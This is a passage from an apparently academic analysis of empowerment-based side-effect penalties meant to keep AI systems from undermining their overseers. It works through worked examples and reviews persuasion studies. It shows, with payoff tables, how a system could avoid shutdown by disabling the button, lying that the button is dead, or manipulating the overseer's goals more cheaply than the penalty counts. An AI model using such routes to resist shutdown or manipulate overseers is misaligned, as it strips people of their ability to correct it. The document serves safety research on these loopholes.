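Krakovna and colleagues considered an empowerment penalty in both papers' discussions of related work. They wrote that maximizing empowerment would lead to interference, and that one possibility would be to penalize a reduction in empowerment relative to the baseline. They meant the agent's own empowerment, not a human's.

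They also explained that such a penalty would miss some side effects, because an agent's empowerment stays the same if it loses access to one state and gains access to another. If an agent replaced the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, so it would receive no penalty when the vase broke.

Empowerment doesn't depend on which outcomes a person can bring about, as long as they are distinct. Suppose the system rewires the overseer's shutdown button so that it rings a bell. She can now continue, revise, pause or ring the bell. She still has four distinct outcomes, or 2 bits of empowerment, so the penalty is zero even though she can no longer shut the system down. The measure also doesn't depend on her goals, so it can't reflect that she cared about shutting the system down and has no use for a bell.

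### Keeping track of which outcomes are lost

Two other measures do register the swap. *Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, checks every state separately and averages the losses. *Attainable utility preservation* replaces the states with a set of reward functions and asks how well the agent could do at each. Their formulas are

$$d_{RR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{S}}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),0\big),\qquad d_{AU}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big|V_r(s')-V_r(s)\big|.$$

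$R(s;x)$ is how easily the agent can reach state $x$ from state $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $V_r(s)$ is the most reward it could collect from $s$ if $r$ were its reward function. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* notes that relative reachability penalizes only losses, while attainable utility preservation penalizes changes in either direction. Suppose we applied both to the overseer, with five possible states: her four original outcomes and the bell. She has lost one of the five, shutdown, so relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.2. With one reward function for each state, attainable utility preservation gives 0.4, because it counts the gain of the bell as well as the loss of shutdown.

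However, their designers defined both measures in terms of what the machine can do, as Heitzig and Potham also point out. This can work against an overseer. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, an off switch would end the agent's run before it reached its goal, but the agent could disable the switch. When the baseline was inaction from the start, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for both losses and gains left it alone. This is probably because a running machine can do more than one that is off, so disabling the switch counts as a gain. But penalizing gains can also discourage the agent from making changes people would want.

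Measuring the overseer's empowerment instead does not by itself solve the problem. Suppose she shuts the system down at six every evening, whatever it has been doing, and this leaves her with a single possible outcome, or 0 bits, for the rest of the night. If the baseline is the starting state, the system is penalized for 2 bits an hour if it lets her shut it down and only 0.42 if it cuts the shutdown wire, so cutting the wire brings the smaller penalty. If the baseline is what would have happened had the system done nothing from the start, letting her shut it down brings no penalty. But if the system cuts the wire at five, it is penalized for 0.42 bits for one hour and then for nothing, because her baseline after six is 0 bits. A restart button would reduce the problem, provided the measure covers a long enough period to include what she could do after restarting the system.

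### From the machine's abilities to other people's

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) shifted the focus from the machine's abilities to everyone else's. In the paper, an agent finishes its task, and then others use the same environment. The agent works from a list of possible *value functions*, each with a probability, so it doesn't need to know who the others are or what they are trying to do. A value function gives the total reward that someone could expect from a given state onward.

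Most of their formulas reward the agent for improving other people's prospects, but one covers only losses. It adds to the agent's reward, at the end of its task, a weighted version of

$$\sum_{V}P(V)\cdot\min\big(V(s_{\text{end}}),V(s_0)\big).$$

The agent loses reward if someone's prospects are worse at the end than in the starting state $s_0$, but gains nothing extra if they are better. The empowerment penalty has the same asymmetry, but this formula measures the reward that others can expect rather than their empowerment. It also requires some idea of what they might value, so it is less goal-agnostic.

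Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out two loopholes. An agent could do damage and then just enough good to cancel it out, or it could put off a penalty that arrives at the end of the task by never finishing. For the simplest of their formulas, they proved that the best policy always finishes the task if every step reduces the agent's reward and the agent doesn't discount future rewards. They tested their approach in a grid world where agents share tools and a single factory key. An agent that considers the others while it works has to weigh the effort of returning a tool it no longer needs against the delay to those who need it.

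*Human Control* analyzes a related requirement called *non-obstruction*. An AI is non-obstructive if switching it on leaves a person no less able to achieve any goal in a chosen set than leaving it off would have. This requirement compares a person's abilities with what they would have been under inaction, but it is a condition for judging a system, not a term in the system's reward.

### How often bystanders lose

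Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) directly measured losses of empowerment in simulated humans in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, now titled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. The paper's test suite, Disempower-Grid, places an assistant and two people in a small grid with walls and movable boxes. The assistant is there to help one person, the user, while the other is a bystander. The two don't compete, since each earns a reward for reaching their own goal whatever the other does.

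To measure disempowerment, Yang and colleagues compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same environment:

$$D_B=J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi).$$

$J_B$ is the sum of the bystander's empowerment over the episode, with later moments counting for less, and $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the policies of the trained and reference assistants. Empowerment is estimated over the next three moves, on the assumption that people move at random. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random. A positive $D_B$ means that the bystander has less empowerment with the trained assistant than with the reference.

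They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each kind either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer and pursue the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Raising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
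| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the columns are statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. The empowerment calculation already models the bystander as moving at random, so the assistant has less reason to do this. In other layouts, an assistant stayed on the bystander's goal or blocked a narrow passage.

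In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner and the assistant leaves the box where it is. This counts as disempowerment because the reference is an assistant that acts at random, and such an assistant sometimes moves the box. If the reference were an assistant that does nothing, the bystander would count as having lost nothing. The percentages therefore depend on the reference, just as a penalty depends on its baseline.

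Yang and colleagues calculated the bystander's losses only after training, so none of these assistants was penalized for them. In a preliminary test of a remedy, they trained assistants in 110 other layouts to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, or *joint empowerment*. Assistants trained only for the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. With joint empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of the 106 and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystanders also earned more reward, but the users earned significantly less.

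Joint empowerment is a bonus, so a one-bit gain for the user cancels a one-bit loss for the bystander. If the bystander's losses were penalized instead, the user's gain in empowerment could not cancel them, though a gain in the user's reward might still offset the penalty. Yang and colleagues note that nobody knows the right weights for the two people, and that with many bystanders, an assistant would need to know what actions are available to each.

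### A floor under human power

Heitzig and Potham suggest a stricter approach, in which preserving long-term human power is a constraint. They measure this power by how well people could attain a wide range of goals. An AI system would pursue some other objective, but it could never let human power decrease or, in a second version, fall below a baseline set by its starting value. The first version also protects every later gain, so if the system gave the overseer a fifth button, it could never let her lose it.

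They warn that such a constraint might make the problem infeasible, meaning that no available action satisfies it. If the pause button is wearing out and nobody makes the replacement part, human power will fall whatever the system does. A penalty would still rank the system's options, but a strict constraint would rule them all out.

Heitzig and Potham use a bonus for human power and do not develop the constraint. The system they analyze *softly maximizes* human power, which means it is more likely to choose actions that lead to more power but does not always choose the best one. Their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and a system that fully maximized it might push those aspects to harmful extremes. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), takes the same approach.

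### What researchers have built

None of these works includes a system trained with a penalty for lost human empowerment. The closest implementations penalize losses in the machine's own abilities or take other agents' expected reward into account.

| Proposal | Whose abilities | Role in the objective | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation | The machine's | Penalty | Tested in grid worlds |
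| Reduced empowerment, from Krakovna and colleagues | The machine's | Penalty | Suggestion |
| Expected reward of others, from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues | Other agents' | Bonus, or a penalty for losses | Approach tested in a grid world |
| Disempowerment, from Yang and colleagues | The bystander's | None | Measured after training |
| Joint empowerment, from Yang and colleagues | The user's and the bystander's | Bonus | Preliminary tests in grid worlds |
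| Long-term human power, from Heitzig and Potham | All humans' | Constraint | Suggestion |

The grid-world results give some guidance on the effects of different baselines, but nothing the agent did in those tests could change what a person wanted. Predictions about how a system would treat an overseer under an empowerment penalty therefore have to come mainly from the formula.

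## Why rewriting a person's goals costs nothing under the penalty

The penalty compares two values of the overseer's empowerment, and her goal appears in neither. A system that changes only what she wants therefore incurs no penalty.

### What goes into the calculation

The overseer in the earlier example cared about her customers until the system, over weeks of conversation, led her to care only about finishing the project. Her old goal is $g$, her new one is $g'$, and her policy $\pi_H(a\mid s,g)$ is the probability that she takes action $a$ in state $s$ when she has goal $g$. Her policy changes with her goal, so she now nearly always presses continue.

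The empowerment formula uses only the outcome probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ and the trial patterns of pressing, $p(a)$, so it includes neither her goal nor her policy. Du and colleagues model the person with both a goal and a policy, but the empowerment term in the assistant's reward depends only on the state the person is in.

Now assume that the rewriting leaves the state, the available actions and the outcome probabilities as they were. Each pattern of pressing then yields the same mutual information as before, so the highest value is also the same:

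$$\mathfrak{E}_H(s;g)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)=\mathfrak{E}_H(s;g')\quad\text{for any two goals } g \text{ and } g'.$$

The overseer's actual habits are very different before and after the conversations, but her empowerment is 2 bits both times, so rewriting her goals adds nothing to the penalty.

### Other measures of a person's options

Some other measures of options, such as relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, detect when a shutdown button has been changed to ring a bell, which empowerment does not. But the proof also applies to these measures when they score what the overseer could do if she acted optimally. In that case, they don't penalize changes to her goals either.

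Oberman provides a general way to see this. Take any policy the person could follow and record how much time the world would then spend in each state and what the person would do there, with later time counting for less. This record, $f_x^{\pi}$, describes one possible future from the starting point $x$. The *feasible set* collects the records for all policies:

$$\mathcal{F}(x)=\{f_x^{\pi} : \pi \text{ a policy}\}.$$

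The set of futures a person could bring about includes those that would follow from policies she would never choose. Changing her goal changes which of these futures she will bring about, but it doesn't add or remove any. Any measure that depends only on the set therefore stays the same. Oberman counts empowerment among these measures, along with POWER, a measure by Turner and colleagues that averages how well an agent could do over many possible reward functions.

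The bell is different because it removes a future from the set, the one in which the overseer shuts the system down. That future is still in the set after a person's goals are rewritten.

Considering every goal a person might have doesn't make the penalty register a change to her actual goals. Oberman shows that one feasible set contains another exactly when the person could do at least as well from the first as from the second, whatever she wanted. So if the two sets are identical, she could do equally well from both, whatever her goal. *Goal-attainment power*, which adds up her chances of reaching each goal she might have, also doesn't register the change, as long as those chances are calculated assuming she would pursue each goal as well as possible. A person who has stopped caring about her customers could still protect them if she wanted to, so her calculated chance of protecting them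 doesn't change.

Oberman's own measure of human power is how much a person could guarantee herself, judged by each possible goal, whatever an advisor told her. Growing reliance on the advisor lowers these guarantees, but a change in what she wants does not, because it would "act on the reference rather than the guarantee".

### When manipulation leaves other traces

The proof assumes that the measure doesn't depend on the person's policy, so it doesn't apply to effective empowerment, which depends on her habits. It also assumes that the state doesn't include her goal. If a designer includes her desires in the state, changing them changes the state, and a measure could in principle register that.

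The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the system changes only the goal. Manipulation can also wear people out. Suppose weeks of late-night conversations leave the overseer so tired that one press in ten goes to a wrong button at random. This has the same effect as buttons that fail one time in ten, and the system is penalized for a loss of about 0.63 bits. Skills can also fade through disuse, as with the driver in Oberman's example, who could no longer find the route alone. But the penalty registers these losses only if the designer's model of the overseer includes her mistakes and skills. If the model describes her as always able to press the right button, her calculated empowerment stays at 2 bits however tired she is.

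It can be hard to tell whether a changed person has lost the ability to take an action or only the wish to take it. If the system had conditioned the overseer to panic whenever she reached for the shutdown button, we could reasonably say that she can no longer press it and stop counting it among her available actions. If she has only stopped caring about the customers, she can still press it just as easily. An empowerment penalty therefore gives the system a reason to avoid crude conditioning and prefer influence that leaves her calm, alert and competent.

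What she is able to do may also depend on what she wants. Her company might revoke her console access after noticing that she no longer cares about customers, or a colleague who must confirm every shutdown might refuse unless she argues for it with conviction. In these cases, rewriting her goals does reduce her options, because it changes what happens when she presses a button.

The proof covers only the moment when the goal changes, but the overseer later acts on her new goal. She might decide that she has no use for a shutdown button and unscrew it. With a starting-state baseline, the system would be penalized for that loss, so it would have an incentive to get her to keep all four buttons but never press the one that stops it.

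This argument applies only partly to deception. For a single press, the formula includes neither the overseer's goal nor her beliefs, so a faked report also leaves her with 2 bits. A measure that covered a longer period and counted only plans she could base on what she sees might register the faked report. She can't carry out the plan "shut down if customers come to harm" when her reports are false, but she still can when her reports are accurate and her goal has been rewritten.

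### Disable the button or change her mind?

Suppose a system operates under the penalty, and its overseer will press shut down with probability 0.9 and otherwise let it continue. The system earns 1 if it is still running afterwards and 0 if it is not. The penalty applies once, to the options the overseer has just before she presses, so choosing shutdown doesn't itself count as a loss.

If the system does nothing, it keeps running one time in ten. If it disables the shutdown button, it certainly keeps running, but the overseer has three outcomes left, or 1.585 bits, and the system pays for the missing 0.415. If it rewrites her goal, it also keeps running and she still has 2 bits, so it pays only the cost of persuading her. With $w$ for the weight of the penalty and $c$ for the cost of persuasion, the expected returns are

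$$R_{\text{nothing}}=0.1,\qquad R_{\text{disable}}=1-0.415\,w,\qquad R_{\text{rewrite}}=1-c.$$

The cost $c$ is in the same units as the system's reward. It covers all the downsides to the system of persuading her, such as computing time, hours away from the project and the risk that someone catches it. The table shows the returns when $c$ is 0.5.

| Penalty weight $w$ | Do nothing | Disable the button | Rewrite the goal | Best choice |
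|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Disable |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.50 | Disable |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 | Rewrite |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.25 | 0.50 | Rewrite |
| 10 | 0.10 | −3.15 | 0.50 | Rewrite |

Above a weight of about 2.17, disabling the button is worse than doing nothing, as the designer intended. But the return for rewriting the person's goals doesn't depend on the weight, so no weight can make rewriting unattractive. In this example, the system switches from disabling the button to rewriting the person's goals at a weight of about 1.20. If a designer saw the system disabling the button and raised the weight from 1 to 3, the system would stop doing that and rewrite the person's goals instead.

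The penalty does work if persuading the overseer lowers the system's own reward enough. When this reduction, $c$, is above 0.9, rewriting her goals is worse for the system than doing nothing, and a penalty weight above 2.17 then leaves it no way to gain by interfering. The threshold is 0.9 because that is the probability of a shutdown. If the overseer were only 20 percent likely to press the button, the system would gain at most 0.2 by persuading her. The system therefore has more to gain from manipulating her when she is more likely to shut it down.

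If persuasion works with probability $m$ and otherwise leaves her as she was, the expected return is $0.1+0.9m-c$, so the attempt is worthwhile whenever $c$ is below $0.9m$. For a method that works half the time, $c$ must be below 0.45.

A starting-state baseline can make matters worse, because it can count a shutdown that the overseer chooses as a loss of all her options. If the designer measures her options after she presses the button, the penalty for a shutdown is $2w$, and the expected return from doing nothing falls to $0.1-1.8w$. Rewriting her goals then gives a higher return whenever $c$ is below $0.9+1.8w$, so increasing the weight $w$ increases how much return the system would give up to change her mind.

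### How cheap is persuasion?

The result now depends on $c$. The closest large body of evidence concerns political opinions and small donations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

In the first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either a person or an AI system, and rated the position again. They did not know which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points compared with this group, more than any group of humans did.

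| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement, in points | Lead of the AI systems, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They spent about eight paid hours preparing, and the best performers in most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues later gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which was not statistically significant.

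The AI systems' lead seems to come from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems moved people by nearly 10 points, about as far as the coached debaters did.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI system or one of 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

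Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026 and found that the effects had mostly faded. Among 2,782 people from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

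### From an opinion to a goal

These results are good evidence that a machine can cheaply change many people's opinions for a short time, but much weaker evidence that it can rewrite their goals. In the policy experiments, the AI systems were told to persuade by providing information. Someone who comes to support a policy because they now think it will shorten hospital waiting lists has changed their opinion of the policy, but not their goal of shorter waiting lists. If the information was false, this is closer to deception than to goal rewriting.

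The topics may also have been easier to change people's minds about than an overseer's goal would be. The debaters chose the ten positions by voting for those they expected to argue most persuasively. An overseer's concern for her customers is probably tied to her training, her job and people she knows, so she would have more to lose by giving it up than someone would by changing an opinion in a paid survey. The donation was at most £1, and most people presumably cared about children before the conversation.

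On the other hand, a system at work has advantages the experiment didn't provide. Each participant met a stranger for a few minutes, whereas an overseer might talk to the same assistant every day for a year and find it reliable. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effects or add to them.

A system may not need a lasting change. In the console example, it earns its reward if the overseer doesn't press the button at one particular moment. An effect that disappears within months can still change her decision if she makes it ten minutes after the conversation. Among people who initially opposed a policy position, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. Some of them may have started near the middle of the scale, so this doesn't mean that an AI system could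 talk half of all determined overseers out of a shutdown, but it does make it hard to assume that $c$ is safely above 0.9.

### Too slow, too visible, too many people to convince?

A natural objection is that cutting a wire takes a second, while changing what someone cares about takes months, may leave a trail of messages and won't work on the rest of the staff. Each of these obstacles makes persuasion harder, and in some workplaces any one of them could be enough to prevent it.

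Whether slowness is an obstacle depends on how long the system has to benefit from the result. Oberman works this out for an advisor that earns a person's approval in each round of advice and can build up the person's reliance on it. In one example, a message that builds reliance immediately lowers the advisor's approval by 0.1, and the first such message adds 0.01 to its approval in every later round. Each round counts 5 percent less than the one before, so the advisor needs fifteen later rounds to make up the loss. It therefore builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. Oberman does not model changes in what the person wants, but a system that rewrites a goal would also lose something early and benefit later, so slow persuasion should be most worthwhile for systems that work with the same person for a long time.

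Participants in the persuasion experiments were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Checking messages one at a time may not help either. In Oberman's model, a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway, so a check on how far each message changes behavior would let it through. Someone who tests the button will discover a cut wire, but the test won't show whether a goal has been rewritten.

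People who read the whole conversation, or who knew the overseer before it began, have a better chance of noticing that her goals have changed. They might remember that she used to stop projects for much less. This could work, but it depends on someone comparing her present wishes with her past ones, and the empowerment penalty doesn't include that comparison.

Additional overseers help in a way that one can calculate. Suppose there are $k$ of them, each able to shut the system down alone and each 90 percent likely to do so independently of the others. Persuading all of them costs $kc$ and is better than doing nothing only if

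$$c<\frac{1-0.1^{k}}{k}.$$

The limit is 0.9 for one overseer, about 0.5 for two and 0.2 for five. With enough overseers, even fairly easy persuasion stops being worthwhile. But the formula assumes the system has to start afresh with each person. If the same argument works on all five, or if the first one to change her mind convinces the others, the total effort rises much more slowly. It would be safer if some overseers never talked to the system.

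A designer can therefore make manipulation unprofitable, but only by raising the cost $c$. The relevant value is the one for the system in use, and it may fall as systems improve. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average.

### The contented slave

A designer could easily include the overseer's wants in the measure by scoring her on whether she can get what she wants. Suppose she wants to shut the system down but her shutdown button is broken, so her score is 0. Repairing the button would raise her score to 1, but teaching her to want the system to keep running would also raise it to 1. A system rewarded for her score would choose whichever was easier.

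In his 1958 essay *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin found this problem in a definition of freedom he attributed to John Stuart Mill. If freedom is the ability to do what one wishes, someone who can do little of what he wishes can become free by wishing for less. Berlin compared this to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off and learning to want nothing that requires a leg. He accepted that giving up desires can bring serenity or strength, but denied that it makes anyone freer.

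Other people can also train a person to give up their wishes. Berlin imagined a tyrant, or a "hidden persuader", who conditions his subjects until they lose their original wishes and embrace the life he has invented for them. By the definition Berlin was criticizing, the tyrant has liberated them. Berlin thought the tyrant might well have made them feel free, but had created "the very antithesis of political freedom".

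The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) makes the same point with a perfectly contented slave, who can satisfy every desire she has. It explains that defenders of *negative liberty*, the absence of external obstacles, avoid calling her free by defining freedom as not being prevented from doing whatever one *might* desire to do. By that definition she is unfree however contented she feels, because she might desire to leave and someone would stop her.

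Empowerment is similarly calculated as the maximum over every pattern of action, rather than from the person's own pattern. So a system can't raise the measure by teaching an overseer with a broken button to be satisfied with the other three, and it doesn't lower the measure by teaching an overseer with four working buttons to ignore one.

A measure can avoid the contented slave problem without leaving out wants altogether, as long as its score never rises because a person has come to want less. In principle, such a measure could stay level in that case and still fall when someone manipulates her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the work of the philosopher John Christman, who argues that freedom depends on how people form their desires. In his account, a person is free if she adopts a way of life after weighing real alternatives, but not if she adopts the same life through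 indoctrination or deceit. A designer could use this account to distinguish an overseer who had reconsidered her goal from one whose goal the system had rewritten, but would need to know the history of her desires, which is much harder to observe than the number of buttons that work.

There is also a political reason for leaving wants out. Berlin feared that rulers who claimed to know people's "real" wishes would feel entitled to override their actual ones. Some liberals therefore prefer to take people's choices at face value, even when internal constraints may be affecting them. Similarly, an AI system meant to protect its overseer's true goals might decide that her order to shut down resulted from bad influence and refuse to obey it.

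Berlin condemned conditioning and thought control, even when well meant, because they treat people as material for someone else's purposes. This objection applies even when people keep their options. Soares and colleagues similarly listed a ban on manipulating the programmers separately from the requirement to preserve the programmers' ability to shut the system down. An empowerment penalty gives a system a reason to meet the shutdown requirement, but not to obey the ban on manipulation.

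## Measures that predict how the person will behave

An empowerment penalty does not change when a system rewrites a person's goals because the standard formula leaves out how the person will behave. Three newer measures include a prediction of this behavior. People with new goals usually act differently, so one might expect these measures to change when their goals do.

In the four-button console test, the overseer wants to shut the system down, but the system leads her to want it to continue. All her buttons still work, and she knows what each one does. A measure passes if its value falls when her goal changes. None of the papers behind the three measures uses this console, so the console figures below are new calculations using the papers' formulas.

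### Effective empowerment and the variety of presses

Effective empowerment, the measure from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, is mutual information calculated from the person's actual habits. The later state in the formula is a random number of steps ahead, and nearer steps are more likely. The full measure adds up the values for all the states that the person and the assistant pass through, counting later ones for less:

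$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,I(a^H_t;s^+\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Myers and colleagues used actual behavior for the practical reason that recordings contain many examples of what people do but none of what a more capable person might have done.

If the overseer presses one of four buttons once, and each button always leads to a different outcome, then the outcome reveals which button she pressed. The mutual information between her choice and the outcome therefore equals the uncertainty about her choice, $\sum_i p_i\log_2(1/p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that she presses button $i$.

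| Overseer | Shut down | Continue | Revise | Pause | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 90% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.63 bits |
| Goal rewritten | 3.3% | 90% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0.63 bits |
| Made indifferent | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2 bits |
| Made certain she wants to continue | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 bits |

The formula depends on the four probabilities but not on which button each belongs to, so replacing the overseer's goal with an equally strong one leaves the value at 0.63 bits. The value changes only when her behavior becomes more or less varied. A penalty would therefore apply if the system persuaded her so thoroughly that she always pressed continue, but the system could avoid it by letting her occasionally press the other buttons.

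If the system talked her into not caring which button she pressed, her effective empowerment would rise by 1.37 bits, to 2 bits. A penalty for losses would not apply, and a system rewarded for effective empowerment would gain by making her indecisive.

Honest information can lower a person's effective empowerment. Suppose an accurate report convinces the overseer that customers are in danger, and her probability of pressing shut down rises from 90 to 99 percent. Her effective empowerment falls to 0.10 bits, so the system is penalized for a loss of 0.53 bits because it told her the truth. It would receive no penalty for a vague report that left her undecided.

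A firm rule lowers the value further. Suppose she always shuts the system down when the report shows harm and lets it continue otherwise. Over a year she uses both buttons, and her choice decides what happens each time. But the formula measures how uncertain her action is to someone who already knows the state, including what the report says. Her rule leaves no uncertainty, so she has 0 bits of effective empowerment in every state.

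Mistakes can raise such a measure. For an overseer who always wants to shut the system down and always presses the right button, it is 0 bits. If she gets tired and one press in ten lands on some other button, it rises to 0.63 bits. The method of Myers and colleagues learns from the actions the assistant observes, and the assistant cannot tell from these whether a press was a choice or a slip.

One might reply with the theorem of Myers and colleagues that links effective empowerment to reward:

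$$\mathcal{E}^{1/2}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J},$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's average reward, $\beta$ is how strongly they favor better actions and $e$ is about 2.72. But the guarantee runs in only one direction. Low effective empowerment doesn't imply low reward, and the overseer who always presses the right button gets exactly what she wants with 0 bits. A penalty would need a guarantee in the other direction, that people are worse off when the measure falls.

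Taking the overseer's habits into account when measuring empowerment also weakens the protection of the shutdown button. Cutting the button's wire reduces ordinary empowerment by 0.42 bits, whatever she tends to press. It reduces effective empowerment by 0.21 bits for the original overseer, if pressing the disconnected button lets the system continue. The system could make the total loss smaller by first persuading her never to press shut down, so that 90 percent of her presses go to continue and 5 percent each to revise and pause. Persuading her reduces effective empowerment by 0.06 bits, and cutting the wire afterwards doesn't reduce it further.

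### Asking what she would do for each goal

A person's habits reflect both what she wants and how well she can get it. Heitzig and Potham separate the two. For each possible goal, their system uses a model of what she would do if she had that goal, and calculates how likely she would be to reach it. It doesn't estimate which goal she actually has.

The calculation for one goal $g$ works backwards from the end:

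$$C^{g}(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the goal is attained in } s,\\ 0 & \text{if the process ends in } s \text{ without it},\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C^{g}(s')\big] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The average in the last line is over the possible next states $s'$, given how the person would pursue $g$, how other people act and what the system does. The discount $\gamma_h$ is slightly below 1, so slower routes to the goal count for a little less. Suppose the person has to press a button and then confirm to shut the system down, and $\gamma_h$ is 0.99. The value is 1 once the system is off, 0.99 just before the confirmation and about 0.98 before the button press.

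The person's goal-attainment power combines the values for all her possible goals:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C^{g}(s)^{\zeta}.$$

Heitzig and Potham require $\zeta$ to be above 1 and recommend 2. Squaring the probability of reaching each goal favors reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, can reach each of four goals with probability one half. The four squares add up to 1, so this person has 0 bits.

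Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from conditions that they think a measure of power should satisfy. One condition is that adding an unreachable goal does not change the result. Another is that power adds up across unrelated situations, which is why the formula has a logarithm. A third, which they call *neutrality*, is that the result depends only on how many goals have each value of $C$, not on which goals they are.

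If there is one goal for each of the console's four outcomes, the overseer has $\log_2 4=2$ bits, ignoring the small discount. Because the measure is neutral between goals, it does not change when the shutdown button is replaced with a bell. If ringing the bell is on the list of possible goals, she can no longer achieve one goal but can now achieve another, so she still has 2 bits.

### What the model of the person adds

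Unlike effective empowerment, goal-attainment power falls when people make mistakes. If the overseer presses the right button nine times out of ten, whatever her goal, each $C$ is 0.9 and her power is 1.70 bits instead of 2.

A system that raises this measure therefore has a reason to help people avoid mistakes. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who chooses between two commands and makes an error 10 percent of the time, with a discount factor of 0.99. Their system would probably ask her to confirm a command once before obeying. By their formula, one confirmation raises her value for each goal from 0.89 to 0.96, but a second would lose more value through delay than it would gain through accuracy.

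Such a measure would also limit the number of choices. With $\zeta=2$, the best menu has about $e^{\beta}-1$ options, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the one she wants. Someone who picks the right button 90 percent of the time when there are four does best with about 26 buttons. Ordinary empowerment would keep rising as a designer added more buttons with distinct outcomes, however confusing the console became.

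*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* tests an earlier version of the measure in a small grid world. A simulated human wants to reach a green square, but a locked door that she can't open blocks her way. The robot doesn't know her goal, so it treats every open cell as a possible goal. It first learned how she would move for each goal and then learned to increase her power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way.

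Heitzig and Potham call this a proof of concept. A robot designed to raise ordinary empowerment would also have a reason to open the door, because the human can reach more cells when it is open. The result therefore doesn't show what the model of her behavior adds. It also isn't evidence about goal rewriting, because the robot had no way to change where she wanted to go.

### A lie about the button, and a new goal

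Suppose the system tells the overseer that her shutdown button is broken, although it works. If she wants to shut the system down, she calls an engineer, who arrives too late. Her value for that goal is 0, and her power falls to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. The table compares this lie with other changes.

| Change | Continue | Revise | Pause | Shut down | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 bits |
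| System cuts the shutdown wire | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.58 bits |
| System says the shutdown button is dead | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.58 bits |
| Half of her presses go to continue out of habit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 bits |
| System rewrites her goal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 bits |

The system is penalized as much for the lie as for cutting the wire, which seems right because either one stops her from shutting it down. But this works only if the designer's model includes her false belief. If the model represented her as always knowing which buttons worked, her measured empowerment would stay at 2 bits.

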